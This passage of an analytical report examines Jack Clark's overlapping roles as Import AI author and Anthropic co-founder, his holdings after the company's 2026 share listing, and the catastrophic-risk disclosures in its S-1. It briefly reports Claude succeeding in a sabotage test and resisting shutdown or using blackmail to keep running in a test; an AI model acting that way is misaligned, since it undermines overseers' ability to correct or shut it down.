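Clark discussed his overlapping roles in October 2026, when he introduced the text of his IMF lecture in Import AI. He called himself "a narrator of what is happening in AI", an agent behind it, and a translator between communities. He said he was trying to be truthful and "clear about my own culpability", and that this work would never be finished.

"Culpability" is a strong word for a company's founder to use about its work, and Anthropic probably wouldn't use it in an announcement. But readers can't tell from the description which role Clark is in when he makes a particular claim. He also doesn't say in the introduction whether anyone at Anthropic approved the text, or whether the opinions were his alone.

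The newsletter's web page discloses that he co-founded Anthropic, but someone who only reads the issues as they arrive could miss this.

His treatment of rivals gives less reason for suspicion. He used OpenAI's o3, not a Claude model, as his main evidence that progress would continue in 2025. He has also reported bad news about Claude, such as its success in the sabotage test.

Clark was harder on a competitor when he represented Anthropic. He told Krishnamoorthi that DeepSeek tests for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that", although Anthropic's own test had found a few refusals. In Import AI, he can be just as severe about Chinese surveillance, but he described a Shenzhen institute's benchmark in the same even tone he uses for American research.

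### What Clark owns

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most any company had raised by going public, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Clark held 242,271,840 shares before the offering, including some options and stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. He and the other six founders were each due to sell 3,378,378 shares. At the offer price, his sale was worth about $280 million before fees, and his remaining 238.9 million shares were worth about $19.8 billion. Three weeks earlier, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had valued the founders' holdings at the lower price from the last private funding round.

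Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds about $239 million to Clark's wealth on paper. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so he has a large financial interest in what investors think of Anthropic during that time.

Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* reports that all seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, though Anthropic states in its filing that the pledges aren't legally binding. If Clark keeps his promise, he would still have about $4 billion at the offer price.

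It is unclear which way his stake in Anthropic would bias his writing. Investors may pay more for the company if they believe him about the speed of progress, and less if his warnings lead to strict regulation. He had a stake in its success long before the listing, but readers can now estimate what that stake is worth.

### Catastrophe as a risk factor

Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to these risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them in its own filing. Anthropic writes that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

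The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) had already reported a similar warning in a leaked draft in September, so the company hadn't added this one at the last minute.

Clark's readers would recognize several of the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns of models that "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep running, as Claude had in the test he described to Congress. The company also says that AI which builds its own successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Clark made the same point in his May essay. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic also says it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophe.

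The difference is that a risk factor has to explain how an event could hurt shareholders, so it describes a model that acts on its own at scale as something that could "adversely affect our business". The type of document explains the cold tone. The number of pages isn't good evidence of how worried the company is, because its lawyers have good reason to list too many risks.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve itself, and the company warns that it could otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic was asking investors to fund a path to AI designing its successors, which Clark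 had presented as a reason to be afraid.

As one of Anthropic's founders, Clark shares responsibility for their letter to prospective shareholders in the company's prospectus. The founders write of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and they present Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world gain the benefits and avoid the dangers. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Investors therefore had some warning that it might put safety ahead of profit, at least in principle.

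### Did the listing change the newsletter?

Clark kept publishing at about the same pace around the listing. He sent issue 455 on 4 May and 22 more over the next 24 weeks, reaching issue 477 on 19 October. By the end of November, at most six weeks later, he had sent another five. Both rates are close to his average over ten years.

Clark's tone in Import AI didn't become obviously more guarded. In November he was still writing about the singularity, misaligned AI and sabotage, though he hadn't yet given the fuller account of the risks he had promised in October. A handful of issues can't show whether he was holding something back.

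US securities law limits how a company may promote itself before it sells shares, so Import AI might have become duller that autumn if it were an official channel. It didn't, but this is only weak evidence that it wasn't one, because Anthropic's lawyers could have read every issue and found nothing to remove.

### A personal voice or a company message?

Import AI contains several things that Anthropic wouldn't say, including some it would prefer Clark not to say, as you would expect if the newsletter is a personal voice that the company tolerates. For example, Clark put the odds of self-building AI at 60%, a figure the official paper left out, and he supported a slowdown early on. The newsletter's form also dates from 2016, before Anthropic existed, so it wasn't created to promote the company.

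In the Import AI issues discussed in earlier sections, Clark never said that Anthropic was wrong about something it was doing at the time. He came closest in February 2023, when he complained that companies were keeping incredible systems locked away. The complaint applied to Anthropic, which hadn't yet released Claude to the public, but he didn't name it.

If Import AI is instead a company message presented as a personal newsletter, one would expect colleagues to help write it, executives to approve it, or issues to appear when they suited Anthropic's plans. There is some evidence that colleagues helped. They gave feedback on the May essay, and Clark's IMF lecture, which he published as an issue, used a scenario from Anthropic's economists. His promise in March 2025 to be more forthright covered Anthropic as well as himself, which suggests a shared plan.

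No public evidence shows that anyone at Anthropic approves issues of Import AI or chooses their timing. Clark also published his essay before the company reused some of its examples in the June paper. In that case, it looks more as though Anthropic adopted his personal message than directed it.

The first reading therefore fits the newsletter better, though the lecture and the essay on AI research are partly products of Clark's job. But "tolerates" isn't quite the right word, because Clark is one of the founders who control Anthropic, even when he disagrees with its official position. He and the other six founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters through a jointly owned company, although an independent trust elects a majority of the board.

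He could make this easier to remember by labelling items that compare Claude with its rivals, as he used to label news about OpenAI.
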